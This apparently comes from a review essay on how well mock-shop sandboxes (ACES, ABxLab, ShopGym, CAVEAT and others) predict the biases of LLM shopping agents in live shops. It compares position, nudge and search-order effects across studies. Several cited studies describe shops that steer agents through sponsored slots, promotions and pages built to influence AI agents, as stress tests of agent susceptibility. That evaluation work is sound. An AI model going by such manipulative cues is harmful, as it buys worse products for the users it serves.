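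The three models from ACES were also tested in ABxLab, so the choice of models does not explain the difference. With fully matched pairs in ABxLab, Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the second product by 23.5 percentage points, GPT-4.1 by 13.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 50.5.

This is not a direct contradiction, since position in a grid and position in a sequence of tabs are different variables. In ACES, position means only where a product appears on the page. An ABxLab agent reads one product's page, takes notes and then opens the other's. When it decides, it can see the second product's page, including the "Add to Cart" button, but has only notes and earlier reasoning about the first. To buy the first product it has to switch back, and the prompt warns it against unnecessary actions. Any of this could favour the second product even if the agent has no preference for later items as such.

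ABxLab also cannot separate viewing order from tab position, because the agent viewed the right-hand tab first and the left-hand tab second. A preference for the second product might therefore be a preference for the left-hand tab, which comes first in the list of open tabs that the agent receives. If so, the two sandboxes' results would differ less than they seem to. Starting the agent on the left-hand tab in some trials could distinguish the two explanations.

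Buecheler and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which was also in ABxLab, by putting both products in a single text prompt. GPT-4o chose the first product 56% of the time, or about 65% when the added sentences gave it little reason to prefer either. In ABxLab's fully matched pairs, it favoured the second product it viewed by 39.5 percentage points. The products and prompts also differed between the studies, so the layout may not be the only cause of the reversal.

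The results are still evidence against assuming that a position effect found in one interface will hold in another. "First" can mean at the top of a grid, at the start of a list or in the tab the agent opened first, and the same model may respond differently to each. A single purchase in a live shop can involve all three. An agent might favour products in the top row when deciding what to open, then favour whichever product page it read last.

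### When the model changes

A sandbox estimate can also go out of date. While Allouah and colleagues were writing their paper, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with the official release. The researchers repeated part of the experiment on the new version with the same products and details, shuffling only the positions.

The top-row coefficient rose from −0.071 in the preview version to 0.586 in the official one, so the favoured row changed from the bottom to the top. Moving a product with a 10% chance of selection from the bottom row to the top would have lowered that chance to 9.4% with the preview version and raised it to 16.6% with the official one. The preview version favoured the bottom row only very slightly, so the main change was the appearance of a clear bias towards the top row.

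The update also changed which products sold, even though the products themselves had not changed. The most popular office lamp and the most popular toilet paper both lost first place, and one fitness watch's market share fell by 25 percentage points.

Models change faster than papers are published. When Cherep and colleagues published the ABxLab results at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, the models they had tested already had successors. Even if a sandbox perfectly predicted purchases in a live shop on the day of the experiment, a seller reading the paper might be dealing with a different model. Live tests have the same weakness, since a retailer that measured Gemini's preferences before the update would also have had to measure them again.

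### Whether the directions survive

Defenders of sandboxes can still argue that the direction of an effect carries over to real purchases, even if its exact size does not. They have a good case for some features. In both ACES and ABxLab, lower prices, higher ratings and endorsements made nearly all the capable models more likely to choose a product, despite the different layouts and choice sets.

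Newer models show some of the same consistency. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had agents buy groceries in a mock shop with two products in each category. The six models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In some trials the shop preselected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. An agent unaffected by these cues would choose the favoured product half the time. With reasoning switched off, the agents chose it about 92% of the time when it was preselected and 96% when it had the satisfaction label. With reasoning set to high, the figures were 86% and 98%.

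Gemini 3.5 Flash with high reasoning was an exception to the averages. It kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, compared with 84% without reasoning, so the effect disappeared. Whether results share a direction can therefore depend on a setting that the shopping agent's user may never see.

Scarcity notices are a harder case for defenders of sandbox estimates. In ACES, the notices had no clear effect on two models and made the third less likely to choose the product. In the matched pairs of Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the product with the notice 95% of the time at equal prices, while Claude Sonnet chose it 19% of the time. The direction of the effect differs between models, so a result from one model is weak evidence of what another would do in any shop.

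The sceptical argument is also incomplete, because all these comparisons are between mock shops. They show that the estimates vary with the choice set, the interface and the model, but not that the effects are smaller in live shops. On a retailer's page of near-identical phone cases with similar prices and ratings, the large effects from the matched pairs could be closer to the truth than the modest ones from the ordinary pairs.

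## The case for building sandboxes that copy the layout of live shops

If agents' choices depend on the products and pages they see, one remedy is to make those in mock shops more realistic. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues at Shopify and North Carolina State University attribute the weaknesses of current sandboxes to how researchers build them. Making a realistic shop by hand is expensive, so the existing ones cover only a narrow range of layouts, catalogues and store policies.

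Live shops are more varied than simulated ones but harder to experiment on. A retailer may reorganise its catalogue between two trials, or show visitors different versions of a page in its own A/B tests. These differences may explain why one agent does better than another. Savadikar and colleagues argue that software can now build realistic mock shops that researchers can freeze, inspect and reset.

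On this view, engineers could add much of what ACES leaves out, such as filter menus and product pages, and researchers could still shuffle the products and assign the badges at random.

### How ShopGym copies a shop

ShopGym works in two phases. First, AI agents explore a live shop and write a specification of it. Then other agents build a new shop from the specification, without access to the original. The main steps are:

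1. A script downloads the shop's homepage, site map, public product catalogue and policy pages.
2. A planning agent reads these files, browses the shop briefly and lists the features to explore, such as the search box, the filters and the cart.
3. For each feature, a new agent opens the shop in a browser, tries the feature out and describes how it works. It leaves out the names of brands, products and people.
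4. A language model merges the descriptions into one specification, which also includes statistics about the catalogue.
5. Language models invent a new catalogue from the specification, with product names, descriptions and images.
6. Coding agents write the shop one feature at a time.
7. Automatic checks confirm that the site builds and its pages load, and another agent looks for faults in a browser. A new coding agent then receives the feedback and makes repairs, for up to 30 rounds.

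The specification for a cookware shop, for example, records 164 products with a median price of $59.99. The shop's collection pages have three columns and show 24 products until the visitor clicks "Load more". Products have star ratings and review counts, and some have a "SALE", "New" or "Bestseller" badge. An agent in a shop built from this specification would see many of the cues that ACES varies, but among three times as many products, each with its own page.

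A researcher can read and edit the specification, for instance to change the number of columns, and then generate a new shop, but the new shop would also differ from the old one in unintended ways. When Savadikar and colleagues generated a furniture shop three times from one specification, the number of links varied by about 8%, and language models rated the shops' visual similarity at 0.83 out of 1. For a study of biases, it would be safer to generate one shop, freeze it and change only the feature of interest.

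Generating each shop with GPT-5.5 costs about $60 and takes a few hours. In seven shops built this way, the checks led to 88 repairs of visual or quality faults and 26 repairs of functional faults, and a person spent about ten minutes on each shop. The low cost makes it practical to test agents in many layouts. The ten generated shops that Savadikar and colleagues compared had between 0 and 93 filter checkboxes on a collection page. Researchers would come close to Brunswik's representative design if they drew the original shops at random from those they wanted to generalise to.

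Other teams build copies in similar ways, though mainly to train agents or test their abilities. *WebAnything* (2026) describes software that records how a real site's pages change when someone uses them, then rebuilds the site to run locally. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026), a coding agent recreates sites from screenshots. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates new sites, but fills them with product information and images from sites such as Amazon and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays.

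### How closely the structure matches

Savadikar and colleagues compared three generated shops with seven live ones. They counted the states of each site, where a state is a page or a version of it with, say, a menu open. The live shops averaged 22 states, close to the generated shops' average of 24. The table gives the other averages.

| Average per shop | Live shops | Generated shops |
|---|---|---|
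| Depth of the page structure | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| Fields to fill in | 25 | 29 |
| Elements to click | 1,724 | 1,494 |
| Menus and similar controls | 49 | 42 |
| Links between states | 314 | 188 |

The pages are about equally complex, but the generated shops have 40% fewer links between states. Savadikar and colleagues say this is largely because they deliberately left out external links, marketing pages and some minor components. An agent looking for a particular saucepan may not need them. But marketing pages can draw attention to certain products, so leaving them out could matter more when the agent is free to choose between products.

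The comparison is also small and did not pair each generated shop with its original. The averages are similar, but that is little evidence of how faithfully ShopGym copies any one shop.

### How closely success rates match

Savadikar and colleagues built three "twin" shops to compare agents' behaviour there with their behaviour in the live originals. The twins use the original shops' product data and imitate their visual style, but have mock names and contact details. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash each had similar success rates in the live shops and the twins.

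In a closer test, GPT-5 attempted each task three times in both the live and twin versions of each shop. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs in the live shops and 72.4% in the twins, taking about 13 steps in both.

| Type of task | Live shops | Twins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 pp |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% | +4.4 pp |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% | −2.2 pp |
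| Use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% | +9.1 pp |
| Complete a longer shopping trip | 60.4% | 55.6% | −4.8 pp |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% | +22.3 pp |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% | +11.1 pp |

The correlation between the two sets of success rates is 0.954, so the types of task that were hard in the live shops were generally hard in the twins. But there are only seven types, and their success rates range so widely, from 11% to 100%, that the correlation can be high even when some of the rates differ considerably. The overall rates are almost equal partly because these differences cancel out.

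The twins made policies easier to find, which Savadikar and colleagues attribute to cleaner code and shorter policy pages. The large percentage difference for returns policies may amount to only two runs, since the figures would fit four successes out of nine in the live shops and six out of nine in the twins.

When they matched the individual runs, 26.8% succeeded in one version of the shop and failed in the other. If success in one version had nothing to do with success in the other, the expected share would be

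$$0.727 \times (1 - 0.724) + (1 - 0.727) \times 0.724 \approx 0.40$$

The twins therefore do better than that, but they are far from reproducing every outcome. Some of the mismatch may come from the agent, which can succeed at a task once and fail the next time in the same shop. Running each task repeatedly in one version would show how much of the mismatch comes from this inconsistency.

Savadikar and colleagues conclude that the sandbox shops require the same broad skills as the live shops, at similar difficulty, but are not replicas of them. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML makes a weaker claim than the full paper, saying only that performance in *ShopGym* and on live shops is "positively correlated".

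There is also evidence that skills learned on copied sites carry over to the originals. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports that a model trained on successful sessions in replicas of Allrecipes, Apple, Hugging Face and GitHub did better on the live sites than a model trained only on a small amount of data from other sites. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra training rather than from the replicas themselves.

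### Why equal success does not mean equal choices

A simulated shop can match the live one in success rates and still give misleading results about biases. In one ShopGym task, the agent must open a collection of knives, apply a filter or sort by price, and add any chef's knife to the cart. Suppose the agent always took the first chef's knife in the live shop and the best-reviewed one in the simulated shop. Its success rate would be 100% in both, but a researcher who used only the simulated shop would miss the agent's position bias.

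An agent might also struggle with a badly built cart in the copied shop, yet prefer the same products as in the live shop when it does manage to buy something.

Savadikar and colleagues deliberately used tasks that software can check. They left out open-ended requests, such as shopping with quality in mind, because several outcomes could be reasonable. Their tests also leave out sponsored listings, recommendations and payment, so they cannot show whether agents avoid sponsored products in a twin as much as in a live shop. The twins do not reproduce the original retailer's brand identity or the measures some retailers take to block agents.

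Some of the sessions might be useful for studying choices. In the browsing tasks, the agent may add any product from a collection, so researchers could compare what it bought in each version of the shop. They would need many more repetitions than for testing whether the agent completes a task, because an agent can spread its choices over dozens of products. SimGym, a related project that uses simulated shoppers for A/B tests, is closer to this comparison.

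### How page design affects success and choice

Research on page design suggests that agents' success rates can stay stable across designs even when their choices vary. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) tested agents on the same interface components in 16 visual themes and six layouts. Agents that read the page's code completed 99.5% of the tasks across the themes, the same share as with plain browser controls. Agents that used images completed 92%, compared with 94% for the plain version.

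The code behind the page mattered more. Gao also compared components that did the same job but came from different software libraries. A mid-sized model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML and 68% to 87% with the libraries. Some libraries hid options until the agent opened a menu, or did not clearly show whether an action had worked. A copy made from screenshots could therefore look right but still be easier or harder than the live shop for an agent that reads the code.

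In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents clicked on an altered item, instead of measuring success. They saved real pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. On each page they changed only the first item's appearance or position, for example by giving it a coloured background or moving it to a sidebar. They ran each of the 48 variants 50 times per agent, and the agents could scroll up and down.

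Coloured backgrounds raised the item's click rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points. OpenAI's computer-use agent, the only commercial model in the study, clicked on the original item 36.4% of the time. The rate rose to 49.6% when the item had an orange background and fell to 5.5% when it was in the sidebar. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, clicked on the original 32% of the time and on a version one and a half times as large 68% of the time. The click rate of another small model, GLM-4.1v-9B, fell from 28% to 3% when the item moved from first place to last.

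Part of the position effect may come from agents overlooking the item. The small model UI-TARS 7B mentioned the item in 55.6% of its written reasoning on the original page, but only 15.5% when the item was in the sidebar.

Appearance most likely mattered so much more here than in Gao's tests because of the type of task. Gao's tasks had a correct outcome, which the agents could usually find in any layout. Yu and colleagues let the agents choose freely what to click on, so a bright background could sway their choice. The studies also used different models, and three of the four that Yu and colleagues tested were small. Clicks may also differ from purchases, since an agent might open a brightly coloured listing and then buy something else.

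Still, these results give anyone who copies a shop a reason to get the colours, sizes and positions right. ShopGym's shops with invented products do not aim for an exact visual match, so the twins are a better starting point for studying choices. The saved pages are simpler to use when one page is enough, since they keep a real shop's layout and products while the researcher controls the change. A result from a page with images may not hold for agents that receive product data as text, as Allouah and colleagues found when they replaced the ACES grid with a list.

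### Agents in a supermarket built for people

Halimeh and colleagues come closer to comparing choices in a copied shop. Their mock supermarket closely follows the one Ingendahl, Hummel and colleagues used to study human shoppers in *Who can be nudged?* The comparison is therefore between people and agents in nearly the same shop, whereas ShopGym compares the same agent in a live shop and in a copy of it.

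In the prompt, the user is planning a meal with friends and needs a few more products. The agent visits the shop and chooses between two products in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. The two products appear side by side, each with a picture and a short description. After choosing, the agent sees a summary and can still change its choices before confirming.

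One third of the agents saw a preselected product in each category, one third saw the label for highest customer satisfaction, and the rest saw no nudge. Halimeh and colleagues randomised the positions and nudged half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so that preferences for particular products would cancel out.

The experiment had 3,600 sessions with six choices each. The next table gives the chance that each model chose the nudged product, as estimated by Halimeh and colleagues' statistical model. The first figure in each pair is with reasoning off and the second is with reasoning set to high.

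| Model | Preselected product | Product with satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% / 73% | 100% / 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% / 88% | 91% / 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% / 48% | 98% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% / 88% | 83% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% / 90% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% / 99% | 97% / 100% |

On average across the models, high reasoning halved the odds of keeping the preselected product and multiplied the odds of following the label by 1.7. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that an agent that deliberates is less likely to accept a selection automatically but pays more attention to information about what other customers think.

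The individual models fit this explanation only partly. High reasoning weakened the effect of the preselection mainly in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and strengthened the effect of the label mainly in GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Several of the others already followed the label almost every time, so its effect could hardly increase. Halimeh and colleagues did not predict the differences between larger and smaller models, and leave them for later studies to confirm.

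### How far the agents resembled people

Ingendahl and colleagues ran two experiments in the original supermarket, with 519 and 1,042 people in Germany. Their coefficients describe how strongly each nudge moved choices away from 50%, and the formula used for ACES converts them into approximate probabilities. Preselecting a product had a coefficient of 0.51 in the first experiment and 0.46 in the second, which gives about a 62% and a 61% chance that people chose it. A label saying that customers recommended the product most had coefficients of 0.32 and 0.48, which gives about a 58% and a 62% chance.

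The nudges worked in the same direction on people and agents, but much more strongly on agents. The odds that a person kept the preselected product were about 1.7 to 1 in the first experiment. For agents, the odds were about 12 to 1 without reasoning and 6 to 1 with it. People responded about equally to the two nudges, whereas the agents on average followed the label more often than the preselection.

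Thinking harder also affected people and models differently. In the second human experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their choices in writing and that experts would rate their arguments. These participants spent an average of 181 seconds in the shop, compared with 148 for the others, but the nudges influenced them just as much. The comparison with models is loose, because asking a person to justify a choice is different from changing a model's reasoning setting.

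The two shops also differed slightly. Halimeh and colleagues translated the text from German to English, and their label referred to customer satisfaction instead of recommendations. These changes seem too small to explain such a large gap, though a claim about satisfaction might be more persuasive than one about recommendations.

An agent that is told to choose a product in every category and complete the purchase may keep a preselected product because it thinks that part of the task is done, rather than because it prefers the product. In a live shop, where the cart usually starts empty, the same agent might have to choose a product itself.

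The choice of products may also have affected the size of the effects. Ingendahl and colleagues had chosen pairs that people liked about equally, which makes it easier for a nudge to change the choice, much as in the matched pairs that Cherep and colleagues used. In a supermarket with dozens of pastas at different prices, an agent would have many other reasons to pick one. Halimeh and colleagues themselves call for experiments in richer and more realistic environments.

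## Whether searching over several steps changes the biases

The mock supermarket that Halimeh and colleagues used showed two products side by side, and ACES shows eight listings at once. In a large live shop, an agent has to find the products first. It may receive dozens of results with little more than a title, a price and a rating, open a few of them and buy one. A good position can then make the agent more likely to open a listing, or more likely to buy the product after opening it.

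### The two stages

If an agent only buys products it has opened, the chance that it buys the product in position *r* is

$$P(\text{buy}_r) = P(\text{open}_r) \times P(\text{buy}_r \mid \text{open}_r)$$

The chance of a sale is the chance that the agent opens the listing, at the inspection stage, multiplied by the chance that it then buys the product, at the choice stage. Suppose an agent opens a kettle's listing 50% of the time when the shop places it near the top and 20% of the time when it is far down. Once the agent has opened the listing, it buys the kettle 20% of the time, regardless of position. The kettle's chance of a sale is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% near the top and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% far down.

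A one-page sandbox that shows everything about every product would test only the second factor. Because that factor is the same at both positions in the list, the researchers would report no position effect, even though moving the kettle down the list cut its sales by more than half.

In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an AI assistant recommends one of five hotels it is given. The paper presents its position effect as a response at the selection stage, separate from retrieval, the step that decides which hotels reach the list. ACES also measures effects at the selection stage, but a model can overlook part of a screenshot, so even a one-page sandbox may include an inspection step that nobody records.

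The two factors can also affect each other, because the chance that an agent buys a listing it has opened depends on how many others it opens. An agent that opens one kettle and stops looking will probably buy it, but one that opens ten has nine other candidates.

### What rank changed for people booking hotels

A field experiment at the travel site Expedia separated the inspection and choice stages for human shoppers. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, analysed 166,036 hotel searches from November 2012 to June 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia listed the hotels in random order. Visitors could click on a hotel to open a page with more pictures and customer reviews, and book it from there. A click therefore marks inspection, and a booking after a click marks choice.

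The table uses the randomly ordered lists and compares each group of positions with position 21 and below, after adjusting for hotel features and destination.

| Position in the list | Difference in chance of a click | Difference in chance of a booking after a click |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +6.2 pp | +0.01 pp |
| 6–10 | +2.7 pp | −0.12 pp |
| 11–15 | +1.4 pp | −0.14 pp |
| 16–20 | +0.8 pp | −0.20 pp |

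Rank clearly changed which hotels people opened, but none of the differences in bookings after a click is distinguishable from zero. The estimates are fairly precise. For the top five positions, the data are compatible with a true difference of about −0.5 to +0.6 percentage points, compared with a booking rate of roughly 6.7% of clicks.

When Expedia used its own ranking, clicks on hotels further down the list were less likely to lead to bookings, as one would expect from a ranking that puts more suitable hotels first.

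Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia often reserved certain places in the list for ads offering an unnamed hotel at a discount. Such an ad pushes the next hotel down one place without changing its order among the hotels. People were less likely to click on a hotel moved down this way, which suggests that reaching a lower position takes effort and that they did not simply read the order as a sign of quality. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average position effect at $1.92, compared with $2.64 in the dissertation. The average hotel in the data cost about $160 a night.

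The data Expedia released have two important limits: they include only searches with at least one click, and they overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this changes the overall rates but not the comparison between positions. Still, the data omit people who looked at the list and clicked on nothing.

The other limit is that most people shown the random lists opened a single hotel, so they were usually deciding whether to book it, not which of several opened hotels to book. Greminger (2021), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, uses the same data and counts an average of 1.14 clicks per search in these lists, with about 8% of searches ending in a booking. An agent instructed to buy something can't leave without buying, and may have several product pages to compare. The flat choice stage in the Expedia data is therefore only weak evidence that agents would have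 one too.

Greminger found that cheaper hotels, and more appealing hotels in general, gained the most clicks and bookings from a higher rank. In Ursu's model, opening a hotel further down the list takes the visitor more effort. In Greminger's, visitors see only the first few hotels at the start and have to scroll to discover the others, so they may never learn that a suitable hotel exists. This difference matters for agents because an agent that receives the whole list as text from a product feed has nothing left to discover, while an agent using a website that shows 24 results per page does.

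### Which listings agents open

Wadi and Ma compared their 7,000 agent sessions with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did. Like people, they were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the decline was smaller. The first factor in the formula therefore varies less for agents, and a one-page sandbox would miss less of the position effect for an agent than for a person.

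The agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle, a pattern absent from the human data. It resembles the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models use information from the middle of a long text less than information from either end. Higher reasoning effort reduced this disadvantage in every model that showed it. ACES uses a grid of eight products, which is probably too short to reveal much of the effect, so a seller in the middle of a long results page would learn little about this risk from it.

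Wadi and Ma suggest that when people delegate the search, the details on display may matter more than placement. The human data came from the field and the agent data from sessions the researchers ran, so the settings could account for some of the difference. But in *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), language models acting as customers also tended to explore broadly, though they chose different products than people did.

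Agents do not always inspect the top result most often. In one experiment, *EcoGEO* (2026) inserted a target page at rank 1, 5 or 10 of the initial search results. In the e-commerce searches, GPT-5.1 opened the target first in 49.6% of cases at rank 1, 61.2% at rank 5 and 59.5% at rank 10. It recommended the target in 61.2%, 71.9% and 71.1% of cases, respectively. The target was part of a set of pages designed to influence AI agents, so ordinary listings might not show the same pattern.

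### When an agent stops looking

An agent can search widely on average and still stop too soon in a particular shop. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine mock marketplaces where agents search, filter, open product pages and check out. Each request includes requirements and preferences that exactly one product meets best, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain conditions. The researchers can record whether the agent buys that product when the shop promotes others.

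In one test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. They ran 60 sessions with the product in each place.

| | Normal place | Sponsored slot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent visited the product | 45 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Agent bought the product | 0 of 60 | 48 of 60 |

The share of visits that led to a purchase rose from zero to 80%. If the slot had affected only inspection, the agents would have opened the product more often but kept rejecting it. Prominence therefore changed the choice as well, unlike in the Expedia data. The slot also carried a sponsored label, so the test does not isolate the effect of position. But the agents in ACES avoided sponsored products, so the label is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

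Early stopping is one explanation. If an agent finds an acceptable product in the first slot and looks no further, that product competes with few others. Li and colleagues found many such sessions, and tested the idea in a shop with 2,112 products across 88 pages of results. The best product was never on the first page. Without promotion, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning found and bought it in 90% of sessions. When the shop used all its promotional methods and filled the first page with favoured products, the model bought a valid but inferior product in all 50 sessions, without going beyond the first page.

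The model could therefore search a large catalogue, but promoted listings led it to stop. Li and colleagues found further evidence of this when they tried to correct the problem by giving the agent a fixed written record of the user's request and a tool for checking, before the purchase, whether it had searched enough. The share of sessions in which it bought the best product rose from zero to 80%. When the agent got only a prompt with similar advice, the share was 13.3%. Each figure comes from just 15 sessions, but the difference is large.

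In a smaller shop with about 70 products per task and all the promotional methods switched on, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 51.7% of sessions at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. This fits Wadi and Ma's finding that position affects the final choice mainly at low effort. However, results from the 88-page shop show that high effort is not always enough.

Li and colleagues designed the shop so that its interests conflict with the user's, and they describe this setup as a stress test. It does not show how often agents stop too soon in live shops, where the first results may well include a good product.

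### Search order in a fact-finding task

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, compared how the order of evidence affects a model when it searches and when it receives all the evidence at once. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on finding facts rather than shopping. Each question was about an invented world (for example, who directed a fictional symposium in 2003), and the documents disagreed about the answer.

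The agent had three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents. The first page of results always had the same three documents, one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one that was irrelevant. The agent saw a title and a nine-word extract for each. Xiao and Yu swapped the positions of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers and measured how much more often the agent gave the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first.

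In the comparison condition, the model had no tools and received the full text of all the relevant documents in its prompt. The table gives the results for six of the models. The last column covers only searches where the misleading document came first and the agent opened the correct one.

| Model | Order effect when searching | Order effect with all evidence in the prompt | Wrong answers after opening the correct document |
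|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 pp | 0.0 pp | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 pp | 0.0 pp | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 pp | 0.0 pp | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 pp | 7.5 pp | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 pp | 0.0 pp | 69% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 pp | 0.5 pp | 66% |

When they searched, nine of the ten models showed a clear order effect of between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Claude Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect. When the models received all the evidence, only Qwen3-Next showed a detectable effect.

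The two models went wrong at different stages. When the misleading document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the correct one in 58 of 200 searches. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but did in 43% of the others, so its errors came mainly from not opening the correct document. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the correct document in 193 of 200 searches and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those. Results from a simulation that leaves out the inspection stage therefore can't be corrected in the same way for both models.

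These results are limited evidence that a sandbox that shows everything at once could miss nearly all of an agent's sensitivity to order, because the two conditions differed in more than whether the model searched. The searching agent began with short extracts and had to use its few tool calls for reading, while the other model had the full text. Xiao and Yu also shuffled the remaining documents separately for each version of the prompt, so the versions differed in more than which document came first.

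The balance of evidence differed too. In the example that Xiao and Yu set out in full, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one, but the first page of search results contains one of each. An agent that reads only that page sees equal support for both answers, whereas a model with all five documents can see which has more. Cherep and colleagues found that nudges had the most influence when two products were evenly matched, and order may likewise have the most influence when the evidence is evenly split. Part of the gap may therefore come from incomplete evidence rather than from searching itself.

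The sizes of these effects are hard to apply to shopping for two further reasons. First, many of the agents declined to choose an answer, which a shopping agent instructed to buy cannot do. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its searches, which may be one reason its order effect was so small. Second, the agents were choosing between contradictory statements, which cannot both be true, whereas several kettles may suit the same user. The study does show that if current models have no order effect when everything is in view, this is poor evidence that order will not matter during a search.

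### When details cost something to look up

Agents also have to decide which details to look up. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of this by the team that ran the 7,000 sessions. The test used Tool-Lab, a mock shop where agents must request each piece of product information separately. Eight models chose between coffee products in packages of different sizes. To find the lowest price for a given weight, an agent had to request both the price and the weight.

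The researchers clearly instructed some agents to find the lowest price per weight and gave others a vaguer goal. Looking up a detail was free for some agents and cost a simulated $10 for others. With the vague goal, agents chose the product with the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions when lookups were free and 29% when they cost $10. With the specific goal, the figures were 94% and 83%.

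The cost therefore reduced good choices by 60 percentage points under a vague goal but only 11 under a specific one. When agents with the vague goal had to pay, they often skipped the package weight and the cents, which were in a separate field from the dollars. That separation is artificial, so the researchers repeated part of the test with the price in one field, though models could still skip the weight.

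ACES resembles the free condition because it puts every available detail on the page. In a live shop, an agent might have to open a product page to learn the package size. This would take time and computing power rather than $10, and some agents have a limit on the number of steps. The direction of the effect probably carries over to live shops better than its size does. An agent with a vague request may choose based on what the results page shows, such as the total price, and never see the details that would have changed its choice.

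### When sellers answer with offers

In some proposed markets, the agent contacts businesses, whose own AI agents reply, instead of opening product pages. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market with 100 customers and 300 businesses. In the restaurant version, each customer's agent looked for particular dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. Bansal and colleagues measured what customers gained from suitable orders, minus what they paid.

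One study compared two kinds of search. In ideal search, the agent received the three businesses that best matched the request. In a more realistic search, it wrote its own query and received pages of ten results, matched only on menu items. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible outcome with ideal search, but customers gained less with realistic search. Ideal search resembles a one-page sandbox because the agent does not have to do the difficult work of finding good candidates.

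When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100 in the restaurant market, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not do better as a result. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

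Bansal and colleagues also tested two kinds of order. When they listed three identical businesses and varied their positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. They then recorded the order in which offers arrived. All the models chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and seldom chose the third. If the offers were as alike as the businesses in the list, the customer lost nothing when an agent accepted the first one. But an agent that accepts the first offer without waiting may miss a better one.

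By contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did show position effects in ACES. When a list has only three businesses, an agent can easily contact them all, so position in the list matters much less and the speed of the reply matters instead. A sandbox with one static page has no seller replies, so it could not detect a large advantage for sellers who answer quickly.

The early stopping that Li and colleagues observed suggests that, on an ordinary website, the first acceptable product page an agent opens may have a similar advantage. In ABxLab, most models favoured the product they viewed second, but both pages were already open and the agent had only two products to consider. Whether an agent favours the first or last product it reads about may depend on whether it can stop after the first.

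### Which way the omission distorts an estimate

The formula for the two stages also gives a way to reason about the error. Divide a product's chance of a sale near the top of the list by its chance far down. This ratio is the product of two others, one for opening the listing and one for buying after opening it:

$$\frac{P(\text{buy}_{\text{top}})}{P(\text{buy}_{\text{low}})} = \frac{P(\text{open}_{\text{top}})}{P(\text{open}_{\text{low}})} \times \frac{P(\text{buy}_{\text{top}} \mid \text{open}_{\text{top}})}{P(\text{buy}_{\text{low}} \mid \text{open}_{\text{low}})}$$

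At best, a one-page sandbox estimates the last ratio, which is 1 for the kettle, while the full position effect is 2.5. If agents open listings near the top more often and otherwise choose as they do in the sandbox, the sandbox estimate of the position effect is too low. The error should be largest when the list is long, opening each listing uses resources, and the first page already offers something acceptable.

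A sandbox estimate can also be too high, because an agent that has read several product pages has more reasons to choose between them than one that has seen only a grid. Suppose the top position triples a product's chance of selection in the sandbox, while in a live shop it makes the agent 1.5 times as likely to open the listing and, after reading the product pages, 1.2 times as likely to buy the product. The full effect in the live shop is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, which is below 3 even though the sandbox left out the opening stage, which favours the top. High reasoning effort makes an overestimate more plausible. An agent that sorts the results by price removes most of the influence of the shop's original order.

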